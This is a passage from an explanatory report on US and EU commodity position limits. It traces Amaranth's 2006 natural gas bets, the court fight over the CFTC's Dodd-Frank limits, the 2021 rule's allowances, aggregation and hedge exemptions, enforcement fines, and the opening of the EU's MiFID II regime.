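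NYMEX also could see only the positions on its own market, a problem that the London Metal Exchange would face in nickel in 2022. For January, it saw that Amaranth was long about 49,000 contracts, when the total was 74,000. For October, it saw 24,000 long contracts, but Amaranth was short almost as many on ICE, so its combined position was close to zero. An exchange that sees only part of a trader's positions can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

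Better information alone would not have stopped Amaranth, because NYMEX had no authority over ICE and the CFTC had no power to limit positions there. If NYMEX had imposed a strict limit of 12,000 contracts, Amaranth might have moved to ICE in February instead of August.

Still, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that by the end of May, Amaranth's NYMEX positions, which the exchange could see, were large enough on their own to justify a reduction. By then Amaranth was already struggling to find buyers. An order in February would have cost it far less, much as a silver limit set before the Hunts bought would have avoided the forced selling of 1980.

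When NYMEX did act, it dealt only with the two contract months closest to expiry. This fits the usual concern about squeezes, but Amaranth's largest bets were on prices for the following winter and spring. NYMEX could therefore regard its August intervention as a success while the fund remained dangerously large.

Fixed limits can be weakly enforced too. Amaranth had a special spot-month limit of 2,500 contracts, instead of the usual 1,000, but exceeded it in February and May. Under NYMEX's rules, each of the first two violations brought only a warning letter.

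### Did anyone else pay for the bet?

Some observers saw the collapse as a sign that the market worked, because a reckless fund lost its investors' money, other firms bought its positions, and Amaranth sold other assets to meet its margin calls. Giberson's main takeaway from the Senate report, in *Amaranth Autopsy*, was that the fund had taken chances in 2005 and been lucky. On this view, regulators don't need to protect professional investors from a bad bet.

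However, at least one other fund failed before Amaranth did. MotherRock, a $300 million hedge fund run by a former NYMEX chairman, had bet that the gap between March and April prices would shrink. On 31 July Amaranth bought more than 10,000 March futures on NYMEX and 13,000 March swaps on ICE, and sold similar numbers for April. It accounted for about two-thirds of NYMEX trading in both contracts. The gap widened by 72 cents in one day, and MotherRock couldn't meet its margin call. MotherRock was also a speculator, but Amaranth's size, and not just MotherRock's wrong forecast, seems to have contributed to its failure.

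The evidence that Amaranth moved prices is strongest over short periods. On 29 August, the gap between October and September prices widened from 37 to 50 cents in about an hour, while Amaranth was buying that spread most heavily. After Amaranth stopped buying, the gap fell by about 40 cents in the last hour. No news about gas supply explained the reversal, although heavy buying by Centaurus helped cause it.

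Amaranth's effect over the whole year is harder to judge. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found a correlation of 0.93 between Amaranth's position in the January contract and the January–November spread from January to April. This proves little by itself, because two things that both rise for four months will usually be closely correlated. The investigators argued that Amaranth must have been the main cause because it held more than half of the long January contracts and more than half of the short November ones. But a share of open interest doesn't measure price impact, since a patient buyer may buy a large position from willing sellers without moving the price much.

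The subcommittee's minority staff were also less certain. They thought Amaranth had sometimes responded to the market instead of driving it. Prices might have fallen in September because the hurricane season was ending without a major storm and forecasters expected a warm winter. But gas stocks had been unusually high all summer, and several traders said they had been afraid to bet against Amaranth even though they thought the spreads were far too wide. Amaranth probably made the winter premium larger and kept it high for longer, but didn't create all of it.

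The cost to consumers is even less certain. The Municipal Gas Authority of Georgia, which supplies gas to local utilities, bought half of its winter gas before September. It said its customers paid $18 million more than they would have at that winter's market prices. Amaranth did not cause all of that difference, because anyone who fixes a price before a mild winter is likely to pay more than someone who waits. Gas producers who sold at the higher prices gained, as did companies that stored summer gas for winter.

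Higher uncertainty may have done more lasting damage. The Georgia authority said its members and industrial customers hedged much less in 2007 because they no longer trusted futures prices. If so, Amaranth's trading discouraged some of the hedgers that futures markets are supposed to help.

### The 2008 law and the manipulation cases

In February 2007 NYMEX began requiring traders who wanted an exemption from its spot-month limit to disclose large positions on other exchanges. The rule didn't cover accountability levels, and by June only two applicants had disclosed such positions.

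Congress closed part of the gap with the CFTC Reauthorization Act of 2008. The Act required exempt markets to adopt position limits or accountability levels for any contract that the CFTC found to play a significant role in setting prices. In 2009 the CFTC made that finding for ICE's main natural gas swap. The Act also let the CFTC enforce limits that exchanges had certified themselves.

This dealt with the unequal treatment of NYMEX and ICE, but not with the tolerance or the delay. ICE could choose accountability levels, as NYMEX had, and raise them as often. Federal natural gas limits still apply only in the spot month. The minority staff had also warned that tighter rules for electronic markets could push traders into private deals by telephone, which would be even harder for regulators to see.

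The authorities also pursued Amaranth for manipulation. On 26 April 2006, Amaranth sold 2,517 May futures in the last four minutes of trading, and the price fell by 17 cents in the last eight minutes. Amaranth said it had waited to see whether it could sell its winter contracts first. In July 2007 the CFTC sued Amaranth and Hunter, alleging that they had tried to lower NYMEX settlement prices to benefit larger positions on ICE. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas markets, brought its own case.

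Amaranth settled with the CFTC and FERC in 2009 for $7.5 million. FERC fined Hunter $30 million, but a federal appeals court threw out the fine in *Hunter v. FERC* (2013) because only the CFTC had authority over futures trading. Hunter settled with the CFTC the next year for $750,000. The agencies' cases concerned a few minutes of trading at the close, not the huge winter positions, which had broken no rule.

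## Why did new US limits take ten years after Dodd-Frank?

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, gave the CFTC 180 days to set position limits for energy and metals and 270 days for farm commodities. But traders did not have to obey federal limits on crude oil, natural gas or silver until January 2022. The CFTC completed a rule in 2011, arguing that the law required it to set limits, but a court threw the rule out because it found the law ambiguous on that point. The agency defended its reading of the law for years before dropping it.

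### The rule of 2011

The CFTC proposed limits in January 2011, received more than 15,000 comments and adopted a final rule that October by three votes to two. Commissioner Michael Dunn, who voted in favour, had said in January that limits might be "a cure for a disease that does not exist". In October he repeated that nobody had shown the agency reliable economic evidence that excessive speculation was affecting the markets it regulates or that limits would prevent it. He voted for the rule because he believed Congress had ordered it: "The law is clear, and I will follow the law." His remarks appear in *International Swaps and Derivatives Association v. United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2012), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruling that struck down the rule.

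The rule covered 28 commodities. Its spot-month limits were a quarter of estimated deliverable supply, much like today's, but it also set limits outside the spot month for all 28. For commodities new to federal limits, those limits were 10 percent of the first 25,000 contracts of open interest plus 2.5 percent of the rest. The rule also applied to swaps whose price depended directly or indirectly on one of the 28 futures contracts.

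Two commissioners, Jill Sommers and Scott O'Malia, voted against the rule. Sommers expected it to hurt hedgers most and possibly raise food and energy costs. O'Malia complained that the agency had not worked out how much speculation was excessive, or used data to check whether these limits would prevent it. The majority answered that "Congress did not give the Commission a choice".

Two trade associations sued: the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association.

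### Did Congress order limits or only allow them?

The dispute was over a few phrases in section 6a of title 7 of the U.S. Code. Under paragraph 1, little changed since 1936, the CFTC "shall, from time to time" fix the limits it finds necessary to prevent the burden of excessive speculation. Under paragraph 2, which Dodd-Frank added, the agency "shall" establish limits for physical commodities, but Congress qualified that word. Judge Robert Wilkins ruled on 28 September 2012, before the CFTC's rule had taken effect.

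| Words in the law | The CFTC's reading | The associations' reading | Wilkins's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as the Commission finds are necessary" (paragraph 1) | No separate finding needed | The agency must first find limits necessary | The associations are right |
| "In accordance with the standards set forth in paragraph (1)" (paragraph 2) | Refers only to adding together positions under common control | Includes the test of necessity | Unclear |
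| "as appropriate" (paragraphs 2, 3 and 5) | The agency chooses the size of each limit | The agency chooses whether to set one | Unclear |
| "the limits required", with deadlines (paragraph 2) | Limits are compulsory | The agency must gather evidence quickly and set limits where needed | Suggests a duty, but does not settle the question |

Wilkins had little doubt about paragraph 1. Federal officials had made findings of necessity for 45 years, starting in 1938, when they stated that grain positions above 2 million bushels tended to cause sudden price changes. Such a finding is easy to make, because it can be a general claim about large positions. Wilkins also accepted that the CFTC could act before any harm occurred, as long as it found the limits necessary to prevent that harm.

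The CFTC pointed to its 1981 rule, adopted after the silver crisis, which required exchanges to set limits without a finding for each market. Congress had amended the law in 1982 without objecting to the rule. Wilkins replied that he could not treat Congress's silence as approval of an interpretation the agency had never stated. The CFTC's *Statement of Dissent, Position Limits for Futures and Swaps*, written by a commissioner who opposed the 2011 rule, describes the 1981 rule differently, as leaving exchanges to decide whether limits were necessary and would work.

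In the 1990s the CFTC had let exchanges replace fixed limits with accountability levels in some markets, which also weakened its case. Wilkins reasoned that the agency had thereby accepted that those markets did not need fixed limits.

Paragraph 2 was harder to interpret. It refers to the standards in paragraph 1, but paragraph 1 never uses the word "standards", so the reference could mean the test of necessity, the rules for adding positions together, both or neither. The CFTC argued that "as appropriate" applied to the nearest words, which in paragraph 2 are about the amount of positions. But in paragraph 3 Congress had written that "the Commission, as appropriate, shall set limits". The nearest word there is "shall", so the CFTC's reading would give it the discretion it denied having.

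The associations also asked why the CFTC had set limits for only 28 physical commodities if the law required them. The agency's lawyer told the court that it planned to limit all the others eventually.

Nineteen senators, some of whom had worked on Dodd-Frank, and a group of House Democrats who had helped negotiate the final text told the court that Congress had meant the limits to be mandatory. Wilkins decided that the statute's wording did not clearly say so. Neither side's reading fits all of that wording. The CFTC's reading makes the reference to paragraph 1 almost useless, while the associations' reading implies that Congress called limits "required" even though the agency might never have to set them.

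An ambiguous law would normally have helped the CFTC because, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, courts then accepted an agency's reasonable reading. But the federal appeals court in Washington had held that the doctrine applied only when the agency recognised that the law was unclear and used its own judgment. The CFTC had said the law left it no discretion, so Wilkins struck down the rule and sent the question back to the agency. He did not decide whether the limits were justified or worth their costs, and he left the CFTC free to decide, after proper thought, that it needed no finding. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference in 2024, so a judge facing the same question today would have to decide which reading is correct.

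### From a mandate to a finding

The CFTC appealed, arguing that it had long been entitled to set limits as a precaution and that Wilkins should have deferred to this view, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC's Appeal Brief on Position Limits Litigation*. The appeals court allowed Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee had investigated Amaranth, to file arguments on behalf of a group of senators (CFTC brief, 2013).

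In December 2013 the CFTC published a new proposal, again for 28 commodities. It now acknowledged that the court had found the law ambiguous, but concluded from its own experience that Congress had ordered limits without requiring it to find them necessary first. It gave three main reasons. Senate investigators had already blamed speculation for up to $25 of the price of a $70 barrel of oil, and for price swings in natural gas, so Congress would not have wanted the agency to repeat their work. The deadlines were too short for a separate inquiry into each market. Congress had also ordered a study of the limits' effects once they were in place, which suggested that it had already decided to impose them.

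The argument from the deadlines is the strongest of these. A Senate subcommittee's staff carried out the investigations, and Congress did not write their conclusions into the law. As a fallback, the CFTC also found that limits were necessary, citing two case studies. Opponents replied that the case studies did not justify the proposed limits and that the agency still had not defined excessive speculation.

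The CFTC revised the plan twice in 2016. In June it proposed changes to the exemptions, and in December it issued a complete new version that covered 25 commodities. The December version appeared three weeks before a new president took office, and the agency never adopted it. The agency completed only one part of the plan that year, a separate rule on which accounts count as one trader's.

Wilkins's ruling explains why the 2011 rule failed but not the whole delay, because the CFTC could still have found limits necessary and adopted them on that basis at any time. The exchanges' own limits and accountability levels stayed in force throughout, which probably made the delay easier to tolerate.

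The CFTC issued a new proposal in February 2020 and approved the final rule on 15 October. Futures and Derivatives Law Report's *Derivatives Position Limits* (2021) counts this as the agency's fifth attempt. The vote was again three to two, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Finalizes Rules on Position Limits, Phase VI Margin Requirements*. Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, a former general counsel of the agency, voted against the rule.

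In the version published in January 2021, the CFTC adopted the reading it had fought in court, that it must find limits necessary before imposing them. It made that finding for 25 futures contracts. It based the finding on each contract's importance to the market for the physical commodity, including the fact that each one ends in delivery, and on the commodity's importance to the national economy.

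Both considerations concern how much damage a distorted price could do. Neither is evidence of how likely speculators are to distort the price or whether a limit would stop them, which is what O'Malia had asked for in 2011. The finding might still satisfy a court, since Wilkins had accepted limits as a precaution, but it doesn't resolve Dunn's doubts about whether limits work.

### The limits now in force

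Nine of the 25 contracts had federal limits before the rule: corn, oats, soybeans, soybean oil, soybean meal, cotton and three kinds of wheat. The rule added limits on seven more farm contracts (including live cattle, coffee and cocoa), four energy contracts and five metals contracts. One of the metals was silver, which received its first federal limit 42 years after the Hunts' position collapsed.

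Spot-month limits may not exceed 25 percent of deliverable supply. The exchanges provide recent data on that supply, and the CFTC verifies the estimates. Some limits fall as the contract nears its end. In crude oil, a trader may hold up to 6,000 contracts from the close of trading three business days before the last trading day, 5,000 from the next close and 4,000 from the one after that. An exchange must also set its own limit for each of these contracts, no higher than the federal one.

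Outside the spot month, only the nine older contracts have federal limits. Suppose one of them has open interest of 400,000 contracts. The limit is 10 percent of the first 50,000, which is 5,000, plus 2.5 percent of the remaining 350,000, which is 8,750. So one speculator may hold up to 13,750 contracts, about 3.4 percent of the market. With open interest of 60,000, the limit would be 5,250 contracts, almost 9 percent. The formula allows a larger share of a small market, even though one trader can usually move the price more easily there.

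The CFTC based the new levels on recent open interest, which had generally grown, so it raised eight of the nine limits and left the one for oats unchanged.

### Why natural gas has five allowances

In most commodities, a trader's cash-settled contracts on all exchanges, plus any equivalent swaps, count towards one spot-month limit. The CFTC made an exception for natural gas in the final rule. In the spot month, a trader may hold up to 2,000 cash-settled contracts tied to NYMEX's Henry Hub futures on each exchange that lists them, and the equivalent of another 2,000 in swaps traded off exchange. When the CFTC published the rule, three exchanges listed such contracts: NYMEX, ICE and the smaller Nodal.

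| Where the trader holds the position | Ordinary limit | Limit for a trader with no physically settled contracts |
|---|---|---|
| NYMEX, physically settled | 2,000 | 0 |
| NYMEX, cash-settled | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| ICE, cash-settled | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Nodal, cash-settled | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| OTC swaps | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Total cash-settled | 8,000 | 40,000 |

A trader who fills all four cash-settled allowances can therefore hold 8,000 cash-settled contracts, plus 2,000 physically settled ones. Each contract covers 10,000 MMBtu, so a ten-cent rise in the settlement price would earn the trader $8 million on the cash-settled contracts alone.

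Separate allowances continued the exchanges' earlier practice. The exchanges had allowed a trader 1,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange, or 5,000 if the trader held no physically settled ones. That condition makes sense because a trader who has to stay out of the physically settled contract will find it harder to push the NYMEX price, as the CFTC accused Amaranth of trying to do. The ordinary allowance has no such condition, so a trader can hold 2,000 contracts in the market that sets the price and four times as many contracts whose payout depends on that price.

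The separate allowances also mean that a trader's combined limit is no longer tied to deliverable supply. A limit of 2,000 contracts, set at or below 25 percent of supply, implies an estimated supply of at least 8,000, so one trader's cash-settled position could be as large as the entire estimated supply. If a fourth exchange listed a matching contract, the combined limit would rise to 10,000 even with no more gas to deliver.

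The exception is stricter in one respect, because traders can't offset positions between exchanges. Someone who is long 3,000 contracts on ICE and short 3,000 on Nodal exceeds both limits, even though their gains and losses from a change in the gas price would cancel out.

### When does a swap count?

In 2006 Amaranth avoided NYMEX's orders by moving to ICE. A trader who reaches a futures limit today might similarly turn to private swaps. Dodd-Frank required the CFTC to limit swaps that are "economically equivalent" to futures. Since January 2023 a swap has counted towards the federal limits only if its material terms are identical to those of a contract already under a limit. The swap and the contract may differ in lot size and in how the parties protect themselves against default. Their delivery dates must be less than one day apart, or less than two days for natural gas.

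This is much narrower than the 2011 rule, which required only a link to the futures price. A trader could evade the limits with a natural gas swap that ends two days after the futures contract and has nearly the same value. But a swap that doesn't count also can't offset futures, so a trader can't use a loosely similar swap to reduce their measured position.

Even for ordinary swaps, the definition is in dispute. Suppose a bank and a refinery agree a swap that pays cash based on the final NYMEX price of July crude oil. The NYMEX contract itself ends in delivery of oil. *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, reports that most of the industry concluded that such a swap doesn't count because of this difference in settlement. In July 2022 the head of the CFTC's market oversight division informally disagreed, telling FIA that in his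 division's view a swap counts if it copies the terms of a cash-settled futures contract that is itself under a limit.

FIA and ISDA asked the CFTC to rule on the question in December 2022. By March 2026 it had not ruled, and each firm had to choose which reading to follow. FIA objects that the staff's approach would cover any swap with a matching price, a test the CFTC had expressly declined to adopt.

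Even so, the staff's reading fits the rule better. The definition compares a swap with any contract under a limit, including cash-settled futures. The CFTC also gave natural gas a separate allowance for cash-settled swaps, which would have little to apply to if swaps based on the NYMEX price did not count. But informal advice from staff doesn't bind the commission, so it remains uncertain how far the limits apply to swaps.

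### Too loose or workable?

The strongest evidence that the rule is too loose is that exchanges may still rely on accountability levels for energy and metals outside the spot month, as NYMEX did with Amaranth. Better Markets, which commented on the 2020 proposal, wants limits to restrain petrol prices, but the federal limits on crude oil and petrol apply only near delivery.

However, a federal limit in the other months might not have been very tight. A formula based on open interest allows large positions in a very large market, even when one trader dominates a single month. Under the 2011 formula, Amaranth's position of about 80,000 contracts for January 2007 would have been legal if total open interest, including swaps, had exceeded about 3.1 million contracts.

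The argument that the rule is workable is based on its flexibility. The CFTC argued that exchanges know their own markets, deal with traders every day and can act faster than a federal agency. It also wanted limits that allowed for differences between commodities and changes in how companies hedge. In 2026, FIA complained mainly about the uncertainty over swaps and did not call for the limits to be removed.

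The limits do restrict some traders. In September 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity dealer $1.5 million for violations that included exceeding the 2,000-contract limit on ICE natural gas in spring 2023. On the same day it fined another firm $800,000 for repeatedly exceeding the federal limit on cash-settled gas contracts, even though two exchanges had given the firm the larger conditional allowance. ICE separately made one trader give up $5 million and pay a $450,000 fine for exceeding its limits. These cases show that regulators detect some violations, but not that the positions had distorted prices.

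According to Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes Framework For Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC had only one commissioner in June 2026, when it proposed a framework for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. The CFTC appears to have proposed no change to the 2021 position limits by early December.

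## Who counts as one trader, and who is exempt?

CFTC Regulation 150.4 aggregates, or adds together, positions under common ownership or control before a federal limit applies. Otherwise, a company could multiply its position limit by ten by creating ten subsidiaries. Other rules exempt positions that hedge a commercial risk.

### Control, ownership and copied strategies

Under the current rule in the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), a trader must count every position in an account whose trading it controls, and the positions of any account or company in which it owns 10 percent or more. People who act together under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one trader.

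The 10 percent threshold comes from the experience of the CFTC's predecessor. The CFTC assumes that someone who has a smaller stake and leaves the trading to others has no real control over it. But in 1988 it acknowledged that some people who owned more than 10 percent of several unrelated accounts clearly could not control the trading in them.

An owned company's positions count in full toward the owner's limit, even if the owner holds only 30 percent of the company. Several firms asked the CFTC to count only the owner's share. It refused, partly because share buybacks and mergers keep changing the percentage, and partly because a large shareholder may influence all of a company's trading.

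Under a separate rule, a trader with positions in more than one account or fund with "substantially identical" strategies must add those positions together, however small the stake in each. Without this rule, someone could buy 9 percent of each of twenty funds that all buy wheat. If each fund held 19,300 contracts, the current all-months limit, those stakes would be equivalent to another 34,740 contracts. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's client note *CFTC Adopts Amended Position Limit Aggregation Rules* (2017), the rule has no exemptions but counts only the trader's proportional share of each fund.

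### When an owner may leave a company out

An owner need not count a company's positions as its own if the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions, and they must use separately developed trading systems. They can't share employees who control trading. Written procedures must keep each from seeing the other's trades and must require separate offices. Risk managers may see both sets of positions, even in real time, but can't share that information with the people who make trading decisions.

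The law firm Akin Gump notes that this exemption is available whatever the size of the stake, so a parent can own all of a subsidiary and still count its positions separately. The CFTC had first proposed requiring majority owners to get individual permission and capping the subsidiary's speculative positions at 20 percent of any limit, but it dropped that plan.

A large group can therefore hold several times the limit without breaking any rule, whereas Salomon had to submit false customer bids to exceed the Treasury's cap. For example, a parent and four wholly owned grain traders that meet all the conditions could together hold 6,000 Chicago wheat contracts in the spot month. The implied deliverable supply may be as low as 4,800 contracts.

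If the five companies really decide separately, none has much reason to pay for a squeeze that mainly benefits the others. But all their profits go to the same owner, who would gain if they cooperated. The limit therefore protects the market only to the extent that the companies keep their decisions separate.

### One group, counted four ways

Suppose a grain company is long 9,000 Chicago wheat contracts outside the spot month. It owns 30 percent of a trading subsidiary that is long 10,000. It also owns 8 percent of a fund that is long 15,000 and follows the same strategy as the company's own account. The limit is 19,300 contracts.

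| Situation | Parent | Subsidiary | Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 20,200 |
| Subsidiary exempt | 9,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 10,200 |
| Subsidiary exempt but follows the same strategy | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 13,200 |
| No exemption, and the parent controls the fund's trading | 9,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 34,000 |

The parent is 900 contracts over the limit unless the exemption applies. If it does, the parent can buy another 9,100 contracts, and the subsidiary can separately hold up to 19,300. Even with the exemption, 30 percent of the subsidiary's position counts toward the parent's limit if the subsidiary copies the parent's strategy.

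In every row, the parent gains or loses as if it held 13,200 wheat contracts: its own 9,000, 30 percent of the subsidiary's position and 8 percent of the fund's. Full aggregation overstates this financial interest, while the exemption usually understates it. Full aggregation makes sense if the parent can direct the subsidiary's trading, but it needlessly restricts a passive investor.

Aggregation can also make a group look smaller. If the subsidiary were short 10,000 contracts instead of long, the parent's combined position would be only 200 contracts long. The exchange operator ICE warned the CFTC that affiliates with large opposite positions might then report only the small difference between them. The agency replied that exchanges could still require separate reports.

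### Temporary relief without an end date

CFTC staff have declined to enforce much of the aggregation rule since 2017, though it remains in force. They have done this through "no-action relief", a promise not to recommend enforcement against people who break a rule in specified ways.

As written, the rule requires an owner to notify the CFTC before relying on the exemption. Under the agency's *No-Action Relief from certain Position Aggregation Requirements under Commission Regulation 150.4* (2017), the owner has to give notice only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and then has five business days. The notice needs to cover only the accounts in question.

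The letter also relaxed the conditions. The ban on knowing each other's trading decisions now covers only derivatives, so an owner may know how its subsidiary trades physical grain, which could matter in a squeeze. An owner that isn't aware of its subsidiary's trading must certify that it does not control that trading, but no longer has to certify that it is unable to. The letter also let more kinds of investors and advisers use a separate exemption for accounts that an independent manager trades.

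Staff no longer enforce the rule on copied strategies unless someone uses several accounts to "willfully circumvent" the limits. In the example, the fund's 1,200 contracts would then not count toward the parent's total. Even if the parent had to count the subsidiary's whole position, its total would be 19,000, just inside the limit. To enforce the rule, officials would have to prove intent, which they don't have to do for an ordinary position limit.

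Asset managers complained, fairly, that nobody had defined "substantially identical", so they couldn't tell which funds to add together. Their trade association, SIFMA AMG, also warned that someone who put $10,000 into each of two $1 billion index funds might have to count all of both funds' positions. The final rule largely deals with that second problem by counting only the investor's share. If each fund held 10,000 wheat contracts, that share would be about a tenth of one contract in each.

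Better Markets argued that the CFTC should treat commodity index traders as one trader because they buy together under a common programme. But funds can follow the same published index without coordinating, and the final rule combines funds only when the same person has positions in them or controls their trading. Grouping funds because they trade alike would in effect limit a whole class of traders.

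The CFTC and FIA disagreed about how many notices there would be. The CFTC expected about 340 filings a year at a total cost of $1.1 million. FIA predicted thousands, many of them listing companies that never trade futures. Several exchanges told CFTC staff that collecting notices only on request had not weakened their monitoring.

Staff first granted the relief for two years to test its effects before the agency wrote a permanent rule. They renewed it in 2019 and 2022. In June 2025 FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025), which represent futures firms, hedge funds and asset managers, asked for another extension. Staff agreed in July and set no fixed end date. According to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), the relief lasts until a new rule takes effect.

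In May 2026 the CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirmed that traders were not submitting the reports and called its paperwork estimates "hypothetical". The relief saves firms a lot of routine filing, but it leaves the agency without a standing list of the groups that count their affiliates separately, and the agency must notice a suspicious position before asking about it.

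### Three tests for a hedge

A position qualifies as a bona fide hedge only if it passes three tests, which FIA sets out in its presentation on the 2021 rule:

- **Temporary substitute:** The position must stand in for a purchase or sale in the physical market, now or later. A miller can buy futures before it buys wheat. A pension fund that buys them as protection against inflation fails, because it doesn't produce, sell or use wheat.
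- **Economically appropriate:** The position must reduce a price risk in the firm's business. Bad weather or political turmoil can affect how the firm judges that risk, but the firm can't use the exemption for a danger unrelated to the commodity's price.
- **Change in value:** The risk must come from a possible change in the value of something the firm owns, owes or supplies, such as grain in a silo.

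The CFTC also publishes a list of hedges that qualify automatically under the federal limits. These are the main ones, with invented examples:

| Listed hedge | Example | What the 2021 rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks and fixed-price purchases | A merchant sells futures against wheat in its silos | Nothing |
| Fixed-price sales | An exporter has promised corn at a set price and buys futures | Nothing |
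| Expected production | A farmer sells futures against a future crop | Removed the 12-month maximum |
| Expected needs | A miller buys futures for wheat it will need | Removed the 12-month maximum |
| Expected merchandising | A merchant hedges wheat it plans to buy and resell | New, for merchants only, up to 12 months' supply |
| Related commodities | An airline hedges jet fuel with heating oil futures | Removed restrictions in the last five days of trading |

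The rule also added hedges by agents, hedges of services a firm expects to provide or buy, and short positions that protect expected royalties on minerals.

Hedgers can also speculate, and the two activities are hard to separate. Suppose a merchant owns 5 million bushels of wheat and has already agreed to sell 3 million at a fixed price. Only the other 2 million are exposed to a fall in price, and 400 short contracts would cover them. If the merchant counted its stocks but ignored its sales, it could sell 1,000 contracts as a hedge, and 600 of those would be a bet on a lower price.

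The CFTC expects most firms to hedge their net exposure. A firm may hedge its inventory and sales separately, but only if it has measured risk that way in the past and isn't trying to evade the limits. This safeguard relies on the firm's own records, which an exchange or the CFTC sees only if it asks for them.

Expected merchandising is even harder to check, because the hedge depends on a plan. A merchant that says it will buy and resell 10 million bushels could hold 2,000 contracts and later abandon the plan. The cap of 12 months' supply limits the size of such a position, but a merchant can stay under the cap without ever meaning to trade the grain. In March 2026 FIA still listed what evidence merchants must provide as an open question.

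### How exchanges decide

Even a trader with a listed hedge has to ask the exchange for an exemption from the exchange's own limit. The exchange may refuse, attach conditions or restrict the hedge in the last five days of trading.

For an unlisted hedge, the trader normally applies to the exchange before exceeding the limit. If the need was sudden and unforeseen, the exchange may also accept an application up to five days afterwards. If the exchange approves, the trader can exceed the federal limit too, while the CFTC has ten days to object, or two for a late application. Objecting requires a vote by the commission itself, not a staff decision. If the commission does nothing, the approval stands. It can still withdraw the exemption later, but must give the trader a reasonable time to reduce the position.

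Traders may apply directly to the CFTC for an exemption, but it has no deadline to answer, and they would still need the exchange's approval. Most will therefore go to the exchange first. But exchanges earn fees from the traders they exempt, and they don't all recognise the same exemptions. ICE exempts calendar spreads, such as Amaranth's bets on natural gas, while CME Group does not.

### Swap dealers and index investors

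Until 2023 some swap dealers could exceed the limits to cover swaps with investors who had no physical commodity to hedge. Berkovitz traces this practice to 1987, when the CFTC decided that its definition of hedging should extend beyond risks in the physical market. A few months later it let exchanges exempt "risk management" positions case by case. Applicants had to show a need and normally also had to trade in the underlying market. In 1991 CFTC staff exempted a dealer that planned to sell swaps to investors who wanted exposure to commodity indexes, and similar exemptions followed.

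Suppose a pension fund buys a swap that pays out when a commodity index rises. The bank on the other side would lose money if the index rose, so it buys wheat and other futures whose gains would offset that loss. For the bank, this is a hedge. But the pension fund is making much the same bet as if it had bought the futures itself, and a direct purchase would have counted towards the limits.

The campaign group Occupy the SEC complained to the CFTC that index traders moved prices through sheer volume, for reasons unrelated to the commodities. A limit on each investor would not necessarily have prevented this, since many pension funds could each have stayed below it and still bought heavily together. In that case, the exemption's only effect was to let one bank hold the futures for all of them.

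The exemption was harder to defend when a single investor wanted, say, 40,000 wheat contracts. The investor could buy a swap of that size from a bank, because swaps then had no position limits, and the bank could buy the futures under its exemption. The investor would then have a position that it could not legally have built on the exchange.

In September 2008 a CFTC report on swap dealers and index traders recommended reviewing the dealers' exemption from position limits, and in March 2009 the agency asked the public whether to replace it with a narrower one. The 2021 rule ended the exemption. A hedge must now always be connected with producing, selling or using a physical commodity, whereas the old definition said "normally". From 1 January 2023, positions that dealers had built under the old exemptions had to fit within the federal and exchange limits.

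A dealer can still claim a hedge exemption for a "pass-through" swap, in which the customer is hedging. If a miller buys a swap on 10 million bushels of wheat to hedge its costs, the dealer can buy 2,000 futures to cover the swap and treat both the swap and the futures as hedges. If a pension fund buys the same swap, the 2,000 futures count towards the dealer's limit.

The customer must state in writing that its swap is a bona fide hedge. The bank may rely on that statement in good faith unless it knows something that would make a reasonable person doubt it. Dealers had asked to rely on a customer's status as a commercial firm, but the CFTC refused because a food company can speculate too. The written statement makes the customer responsible for the claim, though it gives the bank little reason to investigate further.

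### Penalties for misused exemptions

The $1.5 million fine over ICE natural gas in September 2024 was partly for the dealer's failure to meet the requirements of an exemption. According to FIA, the dealer also lacked adequate written procedures for catching improper use of exemptions, and had no system to warn senior managers before it reached a limit. It admitted the violations. ICE separately fined it $1 million over the same positions.

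In August 2024 the CFTC fined another commodity firm and its affiliate $500,000 for exceeding limits in live cattle and crude oil between May and December 2022. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. Their oil positions included options that counted as equivalent to NYMEX crude oil futures, among them cash-settled options on the spread between months. A firm that monitors only its futures can therefore miss a violation.

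In 2023 a federal case over live cattle and feeder cattle, *CFTC v. Easterday*, ended with a $1 million penalty for fraud and for exceeding exchange limits. The same year Challenger Life Company paid $150,000 for exceeding limits on platinum.

Exchanges also punish much smaller violations. In September 2025 ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 and took $6,729 in profits because its position had exceeded its hedge exemption during the day. Two months earlier, CME Group had fined an individual $3,000 for applying for an exemption too late.

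Fines alone may not remove the incentive to exceed a limit. If a firm is 1,000 natural gas contracts over the limit and the price moves 15 cents in its favour, it gains $1.5 million on the excess, as much as the CFTC fined the gas dealer. Taking away the profit is a stronger deterrent. ICE did this when it made another gas trader give up $5 million.

None of the CFTC cases in FIA's summary depended on whether a firm had falsely claimed that affiliated companies traded independently. This may be because firms respect the conditions, or because officials rarely check whether they do.

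## Why did the EU cap every commodity derivative and then retreat?

The European Union put a limit on nearly every commodity derivative in its markets while the CFTC was still arguing over whether it had to set limits. The EU limits took effect in January 2018 under MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. In 2021 EU legislators removed most of them, after complaints that the limits kept small contracts from growing.

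### One method for every contract

The EU was acting on promises by the G20 countries, which agreed in 2009 to regulate commodity derivatives better and in 2011 called for regulators to have formal powers over positions. According to ESMA's consultation paper *MiFID II review report on position limits and position management* (2019), the new limits applied to contracts on freight rates as well as wheat and electricity, whether they were settled by delivery or in cash. Each limit applied to the net position of a whole corporate group, including equivalent OTC contracts. Only non-financial companies could get an exemption for hedging.

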